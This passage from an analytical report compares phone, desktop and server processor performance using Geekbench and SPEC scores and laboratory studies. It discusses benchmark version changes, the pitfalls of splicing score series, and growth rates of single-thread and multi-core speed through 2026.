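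The hypothetical phone and desktop from the discussion of power budgets illustrate the effect on phone-to-desktop comparisons. Their single cores are equally fast, but the desktop has 4.5 times the phone's total throughput. A test in the style of Geekbench 5 would show a gap of nearly 4.5. If the cores instead share one job with a 10% sequential part, Amdahl's law reduces the gap to about 2.3. If a benchmark has three such jobs and a fourth that gains nothing from extra cores, the geometric mean of the gaps is 1.8. Removing jobs like the fourth, as Primate Labs did in version 7, brings the mean back to 2.3. Version 7 should therefore show a larger multi-core gap than version 6, but a much smaller one than version 5.

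Notebookcheck's *Geekbench 7 launches with CUDA support and a major multi-core overhaul* presents the change as a way to stop rewarding chips for using more cores on every job. In practice it can help chips with many cores, because the tests that Primate Labs removed were holding their averages down. For Signal65's *Geekbench 7 Analysis and Early Results* (2026), testers ran versions 6.7.1 and 7.0 on the same four laptops, three times each, and averaged the runs. Scores changed as follows:

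| Laptop chip | Single-core | Multi-core |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | −15% | +16% |
| Apple M5 | −14% | +2% |
| Intel Core Ultra X9 388H | −10% | −2% |
| AMD Ryzen AI 9 465 | −9% | +4% |

On all four laptops, the multi-core score rose relative to the single-core score by 9% to 36%. Signal65 attributes the Snapdragon's large gain to its core count, which Notebookcheck gives as 18. Core count cannot be the whole explanation, since the Intel chip has 16 cores and gained the least. Power limits and the speed at which cores exchange data probably matter too.

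Some owners of many-core machines disliked Geekbench 6 because its multi-core score rose so little with each extra core. A commenter in the AnandTech forum thread *Geekbench 6 released and calibrated against Core i7-12700* argued that reporting only best-case scaling does buyers a disservice, because most software does not scale that well. This is a good argument for a person choosing a computer, but it is less relevant to somebody estimating the world's computing capacity, who needs to know how much separate work all the cores can do at once. ServeTheHome's *Geekbench 7 is Out with a Major Overhaul* (2026) describes the new version as tuned for phones, laptops and modest workstations, and unsuitable for servers. SPECrate is much better for comparing throughput.

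### Splicing, and its error

A series of scores that covers ten years usually has to combine several versions of a benchmark. To splice two versions, an analyst finds chips tested on both, divides the new score by the old one, and multiplies all the other old scores by that factor. The method is accurate only if every chip has roughly the same factor. The single-core scores of Geekbench 6 and 7 show that they do not:

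| Chip | Version 6 | Version 7 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro (phone) | about 3,850 | 3,249 | 0.84 |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 (phone) | 3,753 | 3,142 | 0.84 |
| Snapdragon X2 Elite (laptop) | | | 0.85 |
| Apple M5 (laptop) | | | 0.86 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 7700 (desktop) | 2,835 to 2,958 | 2,500 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Intel Core Ultra X9 388H (laptop) | | | 0.90 |
| AMD Ryzen AI 9 465 (laptop) | | | 0.91 |

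The laptop factors come from Signal65's runs. For the Snapdragon phone chip, PhoneArena gives the version 6 score of a Galaxy S26 Ultra, and Notebookcheck gives the version 7 score. The Ryzen 7 7700 scores 2,500 in version 7 by definition. In the Geekbench Browser, a public database of users' results, three owners' chips scored 2,958, 2,876 and 2,835 in version 6.

Those three results for one model of chip show why pairs from different machines are less reliable. The A19 Pro shows this even more clearly. *iPhone 17 Pro & Air* from heise online found version 6 results for it from about 3,500 to just under 4,000, and suggests that heat may explain the lowest. Dividing 3,249 by those two figures gives factors of 0.93 and 0.81, a wider range than across all the chips in the table. Signal65 avoided this problem by running both versions on the same laptop, though it tested only one laptop per chip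 maker.

Using the wrong factor distorts growth rates. Suppose an AMD laptop chip scored 3,000 in version 6. The phone factor of 0.84 converts this to 2,520, but by Signal65's factor the chip would score about 2,730 in version 7. A series that uses converted scores before 2026 and real version 7 scores afterwards would show AMD chips jumping by 8%, even though only the benchmark had changed. Over three years, the jump would make growth of 8% a year look like 11%. Desktops would seem to be improving faster than they are, and phones catching up more slowly.

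In Signal65's runs, switching to version 7 raised the scores of the two x86 chips by about 5 to 7% relative to those of the two Arm chips. It is safest to calculate the phone-to-desktop gap separately within each version. A series that has to cross versions needs separate conversion factors for Arm and x86 chips, preferably based on several machines tested on both versions.

Even small updates to Geekbench can make scores hard to compare. According to TechSpot, version 6.1 gave single-core scores up to 5% higher and multi-core scores up to 10% higher than version 6.0, because Primate Labs had improved the code. John Poole, the founder of Primate Labs, told Android Authority that users cannot compare scores from versions 5 and 6, and may not be able to compare scores from two point releases of the same version.

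SPEC gives the same warning about its own suites. It offers no formula for converting 2017 scores to 2026 scores and expects the correlation between them to be "far from perfect". It also expects the new numbers to be smaller, because the new reference machine is faster than the old one. ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* ran both suites on the same machines to show how the machines' relative positions change.

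### Disputes about fairness between architectures

Changing the compiler can change the same chip's score. Most of the early SPEC CPU 2026 results in Tom's Hardware's sample used compilers made by hardware vendors. ServeTheHome tested two releases of LLVM, a free compiler, and judged that compiler writers still have considerable room to raise SPEC scores within the rules.

SPEC regulates the tuning and makes testers disclose it. It bans "benchmark specials", optimisations too narrow to reasonably help real programs. For example, a compiler may not recognise a SPEC program by its name. A vendor can defend an optimisation by showing that it speeds up an independently written real program by more than 1.75%, based on the medians of ten runs with it and ten without. In 2026 SPEC also began to report results from vendor-supported and community-supported compilers in separate categories.

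Primate Labs avoids the issue by compiling Geekbench itself, so vendors cannot choose the settings. It compiled version 5 with Clang for Android, Linux and Windows, and with Apple's Xcode, which also uses Clang, for iOS and macOS. However, a chip that needs a newer compiler to reach its full speed cannot do so in Geekbench until Primate Labs releases a new build.

The dispute over special instructions has mostly concerned SME, a set of Arm instructions for multiplying matrices. Apple's M4 chips support SME, and Geekbench 6 uses it in machine-learning tests. Critics objected that the resulting jump in the M4's score did not reflect ordinary software. One reply in the AnandTech thread compared gains in Geekbench 6's Object Detection test, listing the M4 Max at 227.9% relative to the M3 Max, and AMD's Zen 4 chips, which gained new x86 vector instructions, at 242.1% relative to Zen 3.

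Intel's chips benefit too. Chips and Cheese found that Intel's matrix instructions make up only 0.2% of the instructions in Object Detection but greatly reduce the number of other instructions the test needs. So Primate Labs supports special instructions on both architectures.

If a chip runs Object Detection 2.28 times as fast, the geometric mean of Geekbench 6's eight floating-point tests rises by about 11%, and the overall score by about 4%. That can change which chip scores higher when a phone and a desktop are only a few percent apart, so the critics have a point in those cases, but it is too little to explain a decade of phone progress.

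Operating systems also affect scores, because they allocate memory and decide which core runs which thread. To limit this effect, the SPEC committee aims for programs that spend at least 95% of their time in their own code. It makes an exception for common library functions such as memory allocation, since their speed matters to most users.

Power settings had a larger effect in Signal65's tests. On battery, with Windows in its balanced mode, the AMD laptop lost 23% of its single-core Geekbench 7 score and the Intel laptop nearly 16%. The MacBook and the Snapdragon laptop, which also runs Windows, lost nothing. People mostly use phones on battery, so a comparison between a phone and an x86 laptop depends heavily on whether the laptop is plugged in.

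Geekbench's short tests miss much of the slowdown caused by heat. Primate Labs also pauses after each test, for one second in version 5 and two seconds in version 6, so that later tests don't score lower just because of their position. This is reasonable for comparing tests with each other, but it keeps the chip closer to its peak speed. The testing site RTINGS therefore describes its Geekbench results as "cold performance" in *Our Laptop Performance Tests*.

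A SPEC run lasts much longer than a Geekbench run. On a 2019 computer, one copy of each SPECrate integer program takes three to five minutes, so the 14 programs take about an hour, and the rules require at least two passes. Test length may matter little when one core is busy, because a phone core that draws 4 W stays below the roughly 6 W that a large phone can sustain. With all cores busy, a short test measures phones at a speed they cannot maintain, so the gap to desktops looks smaller than it would in an hour-long job.

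Some people also suspect that SPEC's members shape the benchmark in their own favour. The committee for the 2026 suites included AMD, Intel, Nvidia, Ampere, IBM and several server makers. It also included Arm, which designs cores for phones, but not Apple, Qualcomm, Samsung or MediaTek.

Madhav and colleagues reply that the committee closely examines any candidate that seems tuned for one member's architecture, and often rejects it. It turned down a small financial benchmark partly because a member had written it. Many of the programs also run on several different inputs, so an optimisation that helps with only one of them gains little. SPEC reviews the results that testers submit to its website but does not employ independent auditors. Testers may also publish elsewhere without review, though SPEC can demand a new result if it believes somebody has broken the rules.

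## Laboratory measurements of successive phone processors

Published benchmark scores come from many devices with different operating systems and software versions. A laboratory can avoid part of this problem by running the same programs on one phone from each generation. Halpern and colleagues did this for ten phone processors from 2009 to 2015, and Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2022) did it in *More is Different* for six Qualcomm chips from 2017 to 2022. The newest chip in either series is more than four years old, but the two studies still give the clearest picture of how fast phone processors improved under known conditions and where the gains came from.

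### Ten phone processors, 2009 to 2015

Halpern and colleagues chose a top-selling phone for each year, from the Motorola Droid of 2009 to the Samsung Galaxy S6 of 2015. Samsung sold the Galaxy S3, S4 and S5 in two versions, one with a Samsung chip that used Arm's core designs and one with a Qualcomm chip that used Qualcomm's own. The seven generations of phone therefore included ten processors.

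The researchers wanted to measure the peak speed of a single core. Their main tests were CoreMark, a small benchmark for embedded processors, and five programs from SPEC's 2006 suite, including a compiler and a file compressor. They also ran Geekbench, the browser test SunSpider and the memory test Stream. The Droid has only 256 MB of memory, so they gave the SPEC programs smaller inputs than an official SPEC score requires.

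They compiled the benchmarks with version 4.5.2 of the gcc compiler and ran the same compiled files on nine of the ten processors. That version could not produce code for the Galaxy S6's 64-bit instruction set, so they used version 4.8.3 for that phone. These choices probably skewed the results. Version 4.5.2 is older than several of the core designs and may have made them look slower than they were, and the newer version may have made the Galaxy S6 look faster relative to the other nine.

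In *Bridging the Gap Between Mobile CPU Design and User Satisfaction Via Crowdsourcing*, a master's report on the same data, Halpern (2016) acknowledges that a fully isolated comparison of phone CPUs is infeasible. A tester can swap a desktop's processor and keep everything else the same, but a phone's processor comes with its own memory and operating system.

Phones don't report how much power their CPUs use, so the researchers switched off the radio and other unneeded parts, measured each phone's power at the battery 5,000 times a second, and subtracted what the phone drew when idle. The result includes some memory power, but Halpern found that memory took less than 9% of the total on a development board with the same components as one of the phones.

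### Splitting the tenfold gain

On CoreMark and the SPEC programs, the Galaxy S6 was on average ten times as fast as the Droid. In a talk on the paper, Halpern and colleagues split the gain into two factors:

speedup = gain in clock frequency × gain in instructions per cycle.

The clock frequencies of the phones with Arm-designed cores give the first factor.

| Year | Phone | Arm core | Clock | Clock relative to the Droid |
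|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Motorola Droid | Cortex-A8 | 0.6 GHz | 1.0 |
| 2010 | Galaxy S | Cortex-A8 | 1.0 GHz | 1.7 |
| 2011 | Galaxy Nexus | Cortex-A9 | 1.2 GHz | 2.0 |
| 2012 | Galaxy S3 | Cortex-A9 | 1.4 GHz | 2.3 |
| 2013 | Galaxy S4 | Cortex-A15 | 1.6 GHz | 2.7 |
| 2014 | Galaxy S5 | Cortex-A15 | 2.1 GHz | 3.5 |
| 2015 | Galaxy S6 | Cortex-A57 | 2.1 GHz | 3.5 |

Dividing the total gain of 10 times by the frequency gain of 3.5 leaves a factor of about 2.9 for everything else, which the paper gives as "almost 3X". Frequency contributed about 23% a year and design about 19%. The paper also mentions a frequency gain of more than four times, but that refers to the 2.5 GHz Qualcomm version of the Galaxy S5. Multiplying it by 3 would combine figures from two different chips and give a total gain of more than 12 times.

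"Design" here covers every gain that did not come from a higher clock frequency. It includes wider cores, out-of-order execution, larger caches and faster memory, whose data rate rose from 400 MHz to 3.2 GHz over the period. For the Galaxy S6, it also includes the newer compiler. That phone has the same clock frequency as the 2014 model, so its whole advantage over that model counts as "design", and the measurements cannot isolate the compiler's contribution.

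Tenfold growth over the six years from 2009 to 2015 is an average of 47% a year (10^(1/6) ≈ 1.47). Yet the paper gives an average improvement of 32% "generation-to-generation". Six improvements of 32% would produce only a 5.3-fold gain, and a tenfold gain would need more than eight.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers averaged the gains from one processor to the next, not from one year to the next. Ten successive processors make nine steps, and a tenfold gain in nine equal steps would be 29% per step. Uneven steps would have a higher arithmetic mean, so 32% is plausible. The average may also include the other benchmarks, some of which may have improved less. Treating 32% as a yearly rate would give a 16-fold gain over a decade, whereas 47% a year gives 46-fold.

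### Power levelled off, and so did energy per task

Early phone cores became faster while their power fell from 0.8 W in the Droid to 0.5 W in Samsung's version of the Galaxy S3. Better manufacturing explains much of the fall in power. The Galaxy Nexus and Samsung's version of the Galaxy S3 both have Cortex-A9 cores, but the Galaxy S3's chip drew 44% less power. It was made on a 32-nanometre process with a new insulating material that reduced leakage, while the Texas Instruments chip in the Galaxy Nexus was made on a 45-nanometre process. From the Galaxy S4 onwards, cores drew about 1.5 W, and one version of the Galaxy S5 came close to 2 W on the SPEC programs.

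The energy a task uses is power multiplied by time. Halpern and colleagues found that it fell by as much as 80% between the Droid and the Galaxy S3, almost doubled by the Galaxy S5, then fell back to nearly the Galaxy S3's level with the Galaxy S6. These figures imply that the Galaxy S3 was about three times as fast as the Droid (0.5 ÷ 0.8 of the power, for a fifth of the energy). Between the Galaxy S3 in 2012 and the Galaxy S6 in 2015, speed and power both roughly tripled, so a task used about as much energy as before.

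The researchers call this stagnation, which is fair as far as battery use is concerned. But by the cube rule, tripling a core's speed through frequency alone would take 27 times the power. Tripling it for three times the power required considerable progress in transistors and core design. The power draw of phone cores has since risen well above 1.5 W.

Later measurements show mixed gains in the energy efficiency of phone processors running neural networks. *Neural Network Inference on Mobile SoCs* (2019) compared the Exynos 5422, the Samsung chip in the Galaxy S5, with the newer Kirin 970. The Kirin's large cores were more efficient, but for some networks its small cores were little better, because their more complex design added more power than the move from 28 to 10 nanometres could offset. *Smart at what cost?* (2021) tested many neural networks on three generations of Snapdragon hardware.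 Median efficiency rose from 730 to 765 to 873 million operations per second per watt, a total gain of only 20%.

### What faster cores did for users

Halpern and colleagues also tested whether people noticed the extra speed, with 25,478 paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They recorded the touches of somebody using each of 12 apps, then replayed them on a Galaxy S5 with one to four cores switched on at six clock frequencies. The slower settings represented older phones. Each participant watched a video of one run and rated the phone's responsiveness from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "satisfied".

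At settings equivalent to the phones of 2009 and 2010, no app was rated satisfactory. For YouTube on a single core, the average rating rose from 2.98 at 1.0 GHz to 4.17 at 1.5 GHz and did not clearly improve above that. Adding a second core at 1.0 GHz also raised it to 4.17. More demanding programs still needed more speed. Real-time face detection never scored above 3.24, though participants were satisfied with the demanding programs on a desktop.

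Someone watching a video can see a stutter but, unlike someone using the phone, cannot feel a delay after a tap. The researchers checked the videos with a small group in person and found the same trends. Differences of less than about half a point are within the margin of error, so the evidence for the large early gains is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the fastest settings.

### Six Snapdragon chips, 2017 to 2022

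Zhang and colleagues had built a server out of 60 Snapdragon 865 phone chips and wanted to know whether later chips would make such servers more useful. They tested six phones, from the Xiaomi 6 of March 2017 (Snapdragon 835) to the Xiaomi 12S of May 2022 (Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1).

The first workload was ResNet-50, a neural network that recognises objects in images. The team measured its latency, the time to process one image, on the CPU, the GPU and the signal processor, which Qualcomm uses for AI work. The second was live video transcoding, which converts a stream to another format. The phones did this on either the CPU or a dedicated video unit.

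| Workload | Part of the chip | Years | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 latency | CPU | 2017–2022 | 4.8× | 37% |
| ResNet-50 latency | GPU | 2017–2022 | 3.2× | 26% |
| ResNet-50 latency | Signal processor | 2018–2022 | 8.4× | 70% |
| Video transcoding, 1080p presentation | CPU | 2017–2022 | about 4.1× | 33% |
| Video transcoding, two 1080p videos | Video unit | 2017–2020 | 3.2× to 3.8× | 48% to 56% |

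The yearly rates use whole calendar years. Counting the months between release dates lowers the three ResNet-50 rates to about 35%, 25% and 65%.

None of these figures measures single-thread performance. In another test on the Snapdragon 865, ResNet-50 used about 52% of the CPU, equivalent to about four of its eight cores. The network consists mostly of matrix arithmetic, which benefits from special instructions that do little for ordinary programs. The CPU's 37% a year is therefore not a continuation of the 47% a year that Halpern and colleagues measured on one core.

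*AI Benchmark* (2018) reports that the Snapdragon 845's fast cores were about 30% faster than the 835's on the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. This is close to the 26% CPU speedup in the transcoding test by Zhang and colleagues, although the tasks differ.

Software is a larger problem in interpreting the signal processor's improvement of 70% a year. The phones ran Android versions from 7.1.1 to 12, and Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to software. *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) shows how large such an effect can be. Samsung's Exynos 2100 phone chip performed six times as well as its predecessor, although its GPU was only about 40% faster and its NPU had three cores instead of two. Better scheduling had reduced the time the chip spent moving data between its parts.

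However, Qualcomm's peak rating rose from 15 to 26 TOPS, or 73%, between the Snapdragon 865+ and the 888, so a fast rate of improvement for the signal processor is not implausible. The measured rate covers the chip and its software together, on one small network.

The tests were also too short to show how a phone performs once it is fully warm. The team ran each network 1,000 times, which takes about 80 seconds on the Snapdragon 865's CPU and about 10 seconds on its signal processor.

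### What the controlled runs leave out

In controlled runs, the researchers knew exactly which device and software they were testing, and Halpern and colleagues could measure power and separate the effects of frequency and design, which lists of published scores rarely allow. But a laboratory can test only a few phones. From 2010 onwards, all the phones in the first study were Samsung's, and the second covered only Qualcomm's most expensive chips. Neither included Apple's processors, whose cores were faster, or the cheap phones that many people buy.

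Both studies also lack a matched series of desktop or server chips, so neither can show by itself whether phones were catching up. Halpern and colleagues plotted their phones beside published SPEC scores for Intel desktop chips from 2006 to 2015 and concluded that the trends were similar but a huge gap remained. However, official SPEC scores use full-size inputs and compilers that the testers choose, so the comparison is too loose to measure a difference in growth rates.

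Zhang and colleagues ran Geekbench 5 on phone chips and servers, but at only one point in time. A core of the Snapdragon 865 scored 911, against 840 for a core in their Intel Xeon server and 1,121 for one in Amazon's Graviton 3. The 60 phone chips scored 194,100 together, or 3,235 each, while the 40-core Xeon server scored 15,450 and the 64-core Graviton 3 scored 51,379. Single-core scores were similar, as expected from the power limits, but the Xeon server had about 5 times the throughput of one phone chip and the Graviton 3 about 16 times.

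### A later series with desktops in it

No laboratory seems to have published a later study that follows phones and desktops over many generations with the same programs. The nearest equivalent is *Apple Announces The Apple Silicon M1* (Frumusanu, 2020), a review on the website AnandTech, which traces SPEC CPU2006 results from Apple's A9 phone chip of late 2015 to the A14 of 2020. Apple's single-thread performance rose 2.98-fold over those five years, or about 24% a year, while Intel's best rose about 28%, or 5% a year. Apple's phone chips gained about 18% a year relative to Intel's.

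This comparison is much better evidence of convergence than either laboratory study provides, but it covers only two companies, and Intel was progressing unusually slowly. AMD's Ryzen 5000 desktop chips were still faster than the A14 in 2020. A series that used the best desktop chip from any maker would show faster desktop growth and a smaller relative gain for phones. The phone had a clearer advantage in power use. It used 5 W in total, including its memory, while AMD's Ryzen 9 5950X used 49 W without memory.

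AnandTech's *Dominating Mobile Performance* attributes most of the last gain in the series, from the A13 to the A14, to a faster clock. Clock speed rose from 2.66 to 3.0 GHz, and instructions per cycle rose by about 5% on integer programs. Together, these gains come to about 18%, with no increase in power. The review also compared two chips with the same Arm core design, one made on a 7-nanometre process and the other on a 5-nanometre process. The newer process cut power by about 10% at similar speed, so Apple's progress depended on more than better manufacturing.

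According to the same review, a compiler update can raise scores without any change to the chip. A new version of Apple's compiler raised the A13's score on one SPEC program from 47.79 to 64.87, a 36% gain. Spread over the 12 programs in the integer suite, that adds only about 2.6% to the overall score. This would still distort a single year's growth, but it hardly affects a threefold gain over five years.

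Longer series rely on scores that enthusiasts have gathered. Notebookcheck's *2025 vs 2015 iPhone*, for example, relays a Reddit user's compilation of Geekbench results. Notebookcheck also reported an X user's tally in which Apple's instructions per cycle rose by 129% between 2016 and 2024, or about 11% a year. This is well below the 19% a year from design improvements in the early Android phones. The tally covers laptop as well as phone chips, and nobody controlled the runs, but a slowdown would fit the catch-up argument that gains shrink once a designer has adopted the best-known techniques.

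## Published scores of the fastest chips and of the average machine

Comparisons of phone, desktop and server processors up to 2026 rely on scores that manufacturers, reviewers and owners publish. Two phones with the same chip can score 7% apart, but an error of that size matters little when measuring progress over a decade. Published scores also cover many more chips, including Apple's, than the laboratory studies do.

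### Desktop growth rates from 1986 to 2018

Hennessy and Patterson traced the fastest processors on SPEC's integer programs over several decades. The growth rate fell in steps.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | about 1,200× |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | 5.2× |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years | 1.6× |
| 2015–2018 | about 3% | 23 years | 1.1× |

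Power limits ended the rapid growth of the first period around 2003. Some of the later growth in scores came from extra cores, because certain compilers can automatically split a SPEC program across several cores. The growth rates after 2003 therefore probably overstate how much a single core improved.

Extending the 52% annual rate from 2003 to 2018 gives a projected gain of more than 500 times, but the actual gain was about 9 times. Extending the 3% rate from 2018 onward would have underestimated later gains.

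### Desktop chips since 2018

The longest desktop series on a single version of a benchmark uses Geekbench 6, which also runs on older machines.

| Chip | On sale | Cores | Single-core score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7-7700 | January 2017 | 4 | 1,493 | One owner's run |
| Intel Core i9-9900K | October 2018 | 8 | about 1,780 | Estimate from clock frequency |
| Intel Core i7-12700 | January 2022 | 12 | 2,500 | Reference chip, by definition |
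| AMD Ryzen 7 7700 | January 2023 | 8 | 2,835 to 2,958 | Three owners' runs |
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D | March 2025 | 16 | 3,397 | Average of users' results |
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 | 2026 | 16 | about 3,600 | Press comparison |

The first score comes from the Geekbench Browser. The i9-9900K, the leading desktop chip of 2018, had nearly the same core design as the i7-7700 but a peak clock of 5.0 GHz instead of 4.2 GHz. Its score of 1,780 is an estimate, calculated by scaling the i7-7700's score by that ratio. Lilly's *Intel Core Ultra 9 290K Plus Battles Ryzen 9 9950X3D* gives the 9950X3D's average, which was the highest in Geekbench's chart in January 2026. The last figure is from Tom's Hardware's *Apple’s new A20 Pro smartphone chip around 25% faster than its predecessor*.

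The fastest desktop chips improved by about 10% a year from the i9-9900K to either of the last two chips. The i7-12700 and the Ryzen 7 7700 were not the fastest chips of their years, so the middle of the series is slightly too low, but this does not affect the overall rate. If the 2018 estimate is 5% too low, the rate falls to about 9%.

Desktop performance therefore improved about three times as fast after 2018 as in the last years of Hennessy and Patterson's record. Part of the difference may come from the benchmark, since newer vector instructions raise Geekbench scores more than SPEC scores. Competition probably explains more of it, because Intel's slow progress after 2015 let AMD overtake it.

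Which desktop processor is fastest depends on the test. Clubic's *Intel Nova Lake-S* lists average single-thread scores from PassMark's PC benchmark, PerformanceTest, of 5,059 for Intel's Core Ultra 9 285K, 4,805 for AMD's 9950X3D and 4,635 for Intel's older Core i9-14900KF. In Geekbench 6, the 9950X3D is about 6% ahead of the 285K. In CPU-Z, the Core i9-14900KS, which Intel released in early 2024, still held the single-thread record in August 2026, according to HotHardware's *Intel Core Ultra 9 4950K Benchmark Leak Shows Massive Nova Lake Gains* (2026). HotHardware warns that CPU-Z measures only simple arithmetic, unlike any real workload.

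These disagreements are about as large as a year of desktop progress, so a growth rate taken over one or two years can easily be wrong. Desktop makers also release new designs only every two years or so. On PassMark's test, the 285K of October 2024 beat the previous year's 14900KF by 9%, and neither Intel nor AMD had released a clearly faster desktop chip by the autumn of 2026. Clubic reports that an early sample of Intel's next generation, Nova Lake, scored 5,210, only 3% more than the 285K. Early samples often run slower than the finished chips, which Clubic expected in early 2027.

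### Apple's and Qualcomm's phone chips

Apple's recent phone chips all have Geekbench 7 scores. Tom's Hardware's *Apple's A20 Pro shatters Geekbench 7 single-core record* gives the clocks and scores below, and the last column is the single-core score divided by the clock.

| Chip | Year | Peak clock | Single-core | Multi-core | Single-core points per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 Bionic | 2022 | 3.46 GHz | 2,405 | 6,600 | 695 |
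| A17 Pro | 2023 | 3.77 GHz | 2,641 | 7,050 | 701 |
| A18 Pro | 2024 | 4.0 GHz | 3,082 | 8,185 | 771 |
| A19 Pro | 2025 | 4.26 GHz | 3,249 | 9,016 | 763 |
| A20 Pro | 2026 | 4.93 GHz | 4,006 | 11,460 | 813 |

Over the four years, the single-core score rose 13.6% a year and the multi-core score 14.8%. All five chips have two fast cores and four efficiency cores, so the multi-core gain came from faster cores that work together better.

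Most of the single-core gain came from clock frequency, which rose by 9.3% a year, while the score per GHz rose by 4.0%. Intel's desktop Core Ultra 9 290K Plus reaches 5.8 GHz, only 18% above Apple's A20 Pro, and at the recent pace Apple would match it in less than two years. Higher clocks take more power, so Apple's phone chips will probably improve more slowly unless its designers find larger gains per clock cycle.

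The A18 Pro's score in the table looks too high. 凤凰网's *苹果A20 Pro打破跑分记录！干翻一众桌面CPU* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a gain of 13.6% from the A18 Pro to the A19 Pro, while the table implies 5.4%. A 13.6% gain would put the A18 Pro's score at about 2,860. Reviewers using Geekbench 6 found a similar gain of about 15%, which supports this correction. Using the lower score makes the yearly gains more even but leaves the four-year rate unchanged.

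Qualcomm's top chips have improved at a similar rate. In *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 im Benchmark*, La Rocco compared three generations in Geekbench 6.3.

| Chip | Year | Device | Peak clock | Single-core | Multi-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon 8 Elite | 2024 | Asus ROG Phone 9 | 4.32 GHz | 3,191 | 10,119 |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | 2025 | Honor Magic 8 Pro | 4.6 GHz | 3,703 | 10,293 |
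| Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 | 2026 | Qualcomm test device | 5.01 GHz | 4,257 | 12,710 |

The single-core score rose by 15.5% a year and the multi-core score by 12.1%. The newest score comes from Qualcomm's own test device, so phones on sale may score lower. Qualcomm advertises a 13% gain in single-thread speed for the newest chip. La Rocco attributes about 8.5 percentage points of that gain to a higher clock speed and only a small part to a better design. La Rocco also suspects that Qualcomm's core design is reaching its limits.

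Other makers' flagship phones are well behind. In the same tests, Samsung's Exynos 2600 scored 3,255 in single-core, MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 scored 3,150 and Google's Tensor G6 scored 2,688, against 4,744 for the A20 Pro. In Geekbench 7, Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro scored about 1,028, and the A20 Pro scored almost four times as much. US export controls keep Huawei from the most advanced manufacturing, which probably explains much of that difference. Claims about "the best phone chip" therefore often apply only to Apple's chips, and sometimes to Qualcomm's.

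### The A20 Pro against desktop chips

Tom's Hardware reported on 12 September 2026 that the A20 Pro had beaten AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X3D by 26% and Intel's Core i9-14900KS by 32% in Geekbench 7's single-core test. Those leads imply scores of about 3,180 and 3,035 for the desktop chips. The A20 Pro's result was uploaded before the phone went on sale, and Tom's Hardware advised caution.

Raw uploads can be unreliable. Digital Trends' *Apple A20 Pro beats M5 Max in peak single-core Geekbench 7 performance* describes another early result in which Geekbench misidentified the processor as a Pentium II/III, an Intel design from the 1990s. Only the device's model codes pointed to an iPhone 18 Pro Max.

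Reviewers confirmed the score on their phones. Tom's Guide's *iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max benchmarks* reports 4,022 points single-core and 11,543 multi-core, both within 1% of the early upload. In Geekbench 6, La Rocco measured 4,744 and 12,800 on an iPhone 18 Pro Max, compared with 4,719 and 12,677 in the first leak.

The A20 Pro scores 40% above the 9950X3D's average in Geekbench 6 and 26% above it in Geekbench 7. Some of the difference between these leads probably comes from comparing a reviewer's result for the phone with an average of owners' results for the desktop. The rest fits Signal65's finding that x86 chips gained relative to Arm chips when Geekbench moved to version 7. The A20 Pro's lead over the newer 9950X3D2 is about 32% in Geekbench 6.

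Early in 2023, AMD's Ryzen 7 7700 scored 2,500 in Geekbench 7, 4% more than the A16 then in Apple's best phone, and AMD and Intel both sold faster desktop chips than the 7700. By September 2026, the score of AMD's 9950X3D desktop chip was 79% of the A20 Pro's. Phone chips overtook desktop chips because they were improving by 13.6% a year, compared with perhaps 7 to 10% for desktop chips.

Apple's own computers score much closer to its phones. The M5 Max, a laptop chip, scored 3,785 in Geekbench 7, and Digital Trends reports 4,042 for the A20 Pro, which is 7% higher. The M5 Max's cores are one generation older than the A20 Pro's. 凤凰网 attributes part of the phone's lead to its memory, since the A20 Pro can read data from main memory 50% faster than the A19 Pro.

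Apple's lead over AMD and Intel is partly due to timing. Apple updates its phone chip every September, while the leading x86 desktop designs of 2026 date from 2024. AMD had also not yet released its next core design, Zen 6, in desktops. If Intel's finished Nova Lake chips gain only 3%, as the early sample did, they will not catch the A20 Pro. If phone chips still led by 30% after both new generations came out, that would be stronger evidence against the prediction that the segments level off at about the same single-thread speed.

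### Throughput and core counts

When all cores are busy, the phone loses its lead. In Geekbench 6's multi-core test, these computers all score far above the A20 Pro:

| Chip | Type | Cores | Multi-core score | Relative to the A20 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A20 Pro | Phone | 6 | 12,800 | 1.0 |
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D | Desktop | 16 | 22,156 | 1.7 |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 285K | Desktop | 24 | 22,580 | 1.8 |
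| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 | Desktop | 16 | about 28,000 | 2.2 |
| Apple M5 Max | Laptop | 18 | about 29,000 | 2.3 |
| AMD Threadripper Pro 9985WX | Workstation | 64 | 31,573 | 2.5 |

Tom's Hardware also lists a 2024 laptop chip, the AMD Ryzen AI HX 370, at about 14,500 points, and the phone scores only 12% lower. But Geekbench 6 scores rise much more slowly than the number of cores. The workstation chip has more than ten times as many cores as the phone and scores only 2.5 times as much.

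Desktop throughput grew faster than desktop single-thread speed. The four-core i7-7700 scored 5,129 in the same multi-core test, and the 9950X3D scored 4.3 times as high, a gain of about 20% a year over eight years. Apple's phones gained 14.8% a year from 2022 to 2026, in a different version of Geekbench. Mainstream desktop chips went from four cores to 16 by 2019, and AMD has stayed at 16 since, so desktop throughput may grow more slowly than 20% a year in the future.

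Makers of server processors kept adding cores. AMD's largest server processor had 32 cores in 2017, 64 in 2019, 96 in 2022, 192 in 2024 and 256 in 2026, an eightfold increase in nine years. Apple's best phone chip has had six cores since 2017.

AMD's best two-processor servers scored about 700 on the SPECrate 2017 integer programs in 2019 and about 3,000 in 2024, according to results on SPEC's website. That is a 4.3-fold gain in five years, or about 34% a year. The number of cores tripled over the period, and throughput per core rose by about 43%.

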